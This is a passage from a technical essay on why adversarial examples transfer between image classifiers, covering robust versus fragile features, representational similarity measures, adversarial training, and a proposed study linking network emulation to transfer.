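For instance, ear shape might have an average of 0.8, which a permitted change can lower to 0.7. A faint texture might have an average of 0.2, which a permitted change can lower to -0.3. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robust.

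Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are useful by themselves. They changed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until a trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. Pictures of cats might all be labelled "deer", for example, although a person would still see cats. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It had never seen a recognisable deer labelled "deer", so it must have learned from the tiny changes.

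In another version, the new labels were random. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint traces of robust features in the changes could explain at least 23.5 points of that version's 88% accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to the cats labelled "deer", because the visible features in those pictures point to the wrong class and should lower the score.

Ilyas and colleagues then linked fragile features to transfer. They trained five architectures on pictures they had changed and relabelled using a 50-layer ResNet. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result suggests that transfer happens when networks rely on the same fragile features.

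These features belong to the images, so two networks trained on separate images from the same source are likely to learn similar ones. Similar training images could explain transfer between A and B, just as they could explain fast emulation. But the five architectures learned different amounts from the same images, so inductive bias also seems to affect which fragile features a network learns.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a tail that reproduces B's robust features may also reproduce some of its fragile ones.

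### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced examples that pushed one ResNet-18 towards a chosen class but had almost no effect on other copies trained from different starting weights.

| Result on CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial examples | Nakkiran's examples |
|---|---|---|
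| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained copy | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row repeats the relabelling experiment. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned nothing useful from the changes. It learned to attach the wrong labels to what the pictures visibly showed, so it did worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. In their view, examples that neither transfer nor help a new network learn strengthen the evidence linking transfer to shared features.

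Such quirks become less common as the allowed change grows. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four extra copies of a 50-layer ResNet and measured how much each adversarial example altered the copies' average answer. They compared this with the usual difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. With pixel changes of up to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful examples altered the copies' answer by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

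Adversarial examples built not to transfer are also more fragile than standard ones. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, standard examples still produced the intended wrong class 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer did so only 3.9% of the time, and most went back to their original class.

Even a second copy of B doesn't share B's private quirks, so that copy should set the ceiling for adversarial examples too.

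### Agreeing on the data with different gradients

Suppose that an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ is 0 in every natural image. The output of A's tail is $f$, and the unit it has to reproduce in B is $g$:

$$f = x_1, \qquad g = x_1 + 10x_2$$

$f$ and $g$ agree on all the data, so R² is 1 no matter how many natural images are tested. But a step of 0.1 in $x_2$ changes $g$ by 1 and doesn't change $f$. The gradient of $f$ is (1, 0) and the gradient of $g$ is (1, 10), so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.1. An adversarial change aimed at $g$ would mainly alter $x_2$, so it would have little effect on $f$.

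The example still works if $x_2$ is small rather than exactly zero. If $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$ varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, R² is still 0.99. The missing 0.01 comes from the direction to which B is most sensitive, even though it looks like noise.

Transfer can also be high when emulation fails. For example, a third unit could be $h = x_3 + 10x_2$, where $x_3$ is unrelated to $x_1$. On natural images with $x_2 = 0$, predicting $g$ from $h$ gives an R² of 0, but a step of 0.1 in $x_2$ still moves both $g$ and $h$ by 1.

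Trained networks show a similar gap between agreement on natural images and on altered ones. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared two ResNet-18s that differed only in their starting weights. For each CIFAR-10 image, they built another image that produced almost the same activations in the first network, as in invariance-aware stitching. They then used CKA to compare the second network's activations for the original and constructed images.

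The two networks had a CKA of 0.967 on natural pictures, but on the matched images it was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. They therefore represented photographs similarly but were insensitive to quite different changes. Nanda and colleagues point out that recording activations can't reveal this, because it depends on what would happen if someone changed the input.

Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains the problem using two imaginary units, one that detects cats' ears and one that detects their tails. The units agree on most photographs because cats usually have both. To separate them, one can adjust a picture of a toucan until the tail unit has the same activation as it does for a cat. The toucan gains a tail but no ears, so the ear unit does not respond. Jones reports that nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary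 photographs and much lower scores on pictures altered in this way.

### Changing the image or changing the activations

An experimenter can also add a small change to a hidden layer instead of the image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* why such changes usually don't transfer, even between networks that give identical answers.

For example, suppose network A has two activations in its last hidden layer and outputs the first. Network B computes the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first activation in each network raises A's output by 1 and has no effect on B's.

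In general, let one network compute $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its activations and $w$ its output weights. Let the other have activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and a change to the image transfers perfectly. If someone instead adds $\delta$ to the activations, the outputs change by

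$$w \cdot \delta \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot Q\delta$$

The most damaging $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the harm to the other network as a fraction of the harm to the first is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, its typical size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 2,048 dimensions, this is about 0.02, and the change is as likely to help the other network as to harm it. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that the cosine is above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than one in 10,000.

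Their experiment with image classifiers used ten ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights to about 95% accuracy. They looked for a single change that would make the networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to build them. Changes to hidden layers were just as effective on the original networks but rarely worked on new ones. Some changes to the earliest layer tested did transfer a little, perhaps because the networks' activations hadn't yet diverged as much.

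These failures don't count against emulation. In the mathematical example, a linear tail can learn $Q^{-1}$ and reproduce the other network's activations exactly. The same matrix also converts the activation change. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the other network moves its output by

$$(Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\delta) = w \cdot \delta$$

which is the full effect. Gupta and colleagues added the same numbers to every network without converting them. An emulation study could pass the activation change through the fitted map first and see how much of the effect returns. Murphy and Brostow's rotated word directions, which kept much of their effect in another language model, suggest that this could work.

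### Transfer as a measure of similarity

If similar networks are vulnerable to the same changes, transfer rates can serve as a similarity score. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used them to compare 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that differences in ability would matter less. Apart from a lower limit that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the score is

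$$\log\left(100 \times \frac{r_{A \to B} + r_{B \to A}}{2}\right)$$

where $r_{A \to B}$ is the share of images on which changes built for A fool B, counting only images that both networks originally classified correctly. If the two rates are 40% and 20%, the score is log 30, or 3.4. The maximum is log 100, or 4.6.

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 design features and tested which best predicted the scores. The architecture type, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components, such as the activation function. The researchers also sorted the networks into ten groups, and most of the standard ResNets fell into one. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that begins by cutting the image into patches, was in a group of mostly transformers that do the same.

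All 69 networks were trained on ImageNet, so shared images and labels can't explain why some pairs were more alike than others. Architecture probably explains much of the variation, although different architectures often come with different training recipes. Linear maps, by contrast, often failed to distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. Adversarial transfer may therefore be better at detecting an architecture's built-in biases, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same networks.

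The score also averages the two directions of transfer, which can differ sharply, so an emulation study should keep the two rates separate. In the example above, a change aimed at $f$ uses only $x_1$ and moves $g$ by the same amount, but a change aimed at $g$ barely affects $f$.

### Are robust networks more alike?

Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on adversarial examples with the correct labels, which discourages it from relying on fragile features. This method changes the training objective, which is an inductive bias, but can keep the original photographs and classes the same. If two networks become more alike when both receive adversarial training, the shared objective is a likely cause.

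*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) compared ImageNet networks on images altered to contain only the features that one of them used. Networks with different architectures became more alike as they became more robust, and the researchers concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. Nanda and colleagues also found that robust networks were more alike on CIFAR-10. The score on matched images was about 0.94 for two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary pair. But when they searched for images that the first network couldn't tell apart and the second could, the score fell below 0.1 even for the robust pair.

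*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On the full ImageNet, more robust networks again had more similar representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure rose reliably with robustness when the networks were compared on ordinary images. With images altered to keep only the features that one network used, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

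On ordinary images, pairs of more robust networks agreed on the class less often. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the answers more alike. They conclude that universality is partial and depends on the setting. A tail might therefore reproduce a robust network's last hidden layer well even though the two original networks often give different answers.

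Transfer rates provide separate evidence. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) covers 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Its main comparison takes image changes built on small networks from four families and tests them on larger networks. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on the changed images, so a lower number means more transfer.

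| Network used to build the change | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Comparing rows within a column is safer than comparing the two columns, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images too. Changes built on robust networks lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 points more than changes built on standard networks did, but lowered the accuracy of standard targets by only 6 points more. The 6-point gap suggests that robust networks produce somewhat more disruptive changes in general, and the much larger gap for robust targets suggests that they also share sensitivities with one another.

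Awad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255 and counted any wrong answer as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that changes this large can damage an image enough to confuse many networks, even ones with nothing in common. Their main test allowed only 4/255 and used images that every network compared had classified correctly. They also tested whether larger changes could make networks choose one particular wrong class, which general damage is unlikely to do.

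Robust networks still shared vulnerabilities under these stricter conditions, even when their architectures differed. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between two networks with the same architecture if only one was robust. This seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' finding that architecture matters most, but they had left out networks with unusual training methods. Architecture makes a large difference among networks with ordinary training, though a strong change to the objective can outweigh it.

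### Would emulation predict transfer?

No published study appears to have tested whether adversarial examples transfer better between networks that emulate each other better. The closest, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), tested whether CKA between convolutional networks predicts transfer rates. A decision-tree model predicted the rates with more than 90% accuracy for some types of attack, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The CKA scores also ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which left little variation from which to learn a general relationship. CKA is also a different measure from emulation error, and the study measured it without comparing how networks respond to changes.

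A direct test would measure two kinds of emulation error. One is the usual error on natural images. The other compares how much the emulated and real activations move when an image changes. Write $\hat{B}(x)$ for the output of A's tail, and let $\Delta \hat{B}$ and $\Delta B_j$ be the movements in the emulated and real activations when $x$ becomes $x + \delta$. The response score is

$$R^2_{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta \hat{B}(x_i) - \Delta B_j(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta B_j(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

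A perfect match scores 1, and a tail whose output doesn't respond scores 0. In the earlier example, $f$ has an ordinary R² of 1, but its response score for steps in $x_2$ is 0.

The image changes used to calculate the response score should come from a third network, C, because using the same adversarial examples to measure both the score and transfer between A and B would make the two related by construction. Testing random changes of the same size would show whether the tail fails on all altered images or only on adversarial ones.

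The transfer tests should follow Wang and colleagues in using small changes and only images that both networks classify correctly. It would also help to divide the rate at which A's adversarial examples fool B by the rate at which B's own fool it, as Wang and colleagues do. A transfer rate of 20% means more if B's own adversarial examples fool it 40% of the time than if they always fool it.

The images used to tune the tail matter too. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched together networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained the connecting layer on ordinary images, the joined network stayed accurate but could lose much of its robustness, even when both halves came from the same robust network. When they also used adversarial examples, they could join two different robust networks and preserve both accuracy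 and robustness. They trained the connecting layers using labels, which may explain part of the drop in robustness.

An emulation study could therefore tune one tail on natural images and an identical one on both natural and altered images. Suppose A's trunk holds both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Tuning only on natural images doesn't teach the tail to use $x_2$, because $x_2$ never varies in them. With altered images added, the tail can learn to give $x_2$ a weight of 10. If the trunk holds only $x_1$, the extra images won't help, so an improvement would show that the trunk already held the missing information.

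The networks should differ in starting weights, architecture, training images and objective. Twenty networks give 380 ordered pairs, but these aren't independent, because each network appears in 38 of them. A fair test would therefore fit the relationship between response score and transfer on some networks, then predict transfer between networks left out of the fit. The experimenter would then check whether the response score improves a prediction that already uses natural-image error, each network's accuracy and whether the two share an architecture.

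The evidence so far suggests that natural-image error would predict transfer only weakly. It would probably distinguish networks that share almost nothing from those that share a good deal, but Nanda and colleagues' two ResNets differed greatly despite a nearly perfect score on natural images. The response score should predict transfer better, because it measures movement in the directions that adversarial examples use. If natural-image error predicted transfer just as well, fast emulation would be better evidence about two networks' gradients than the examples here suggest.
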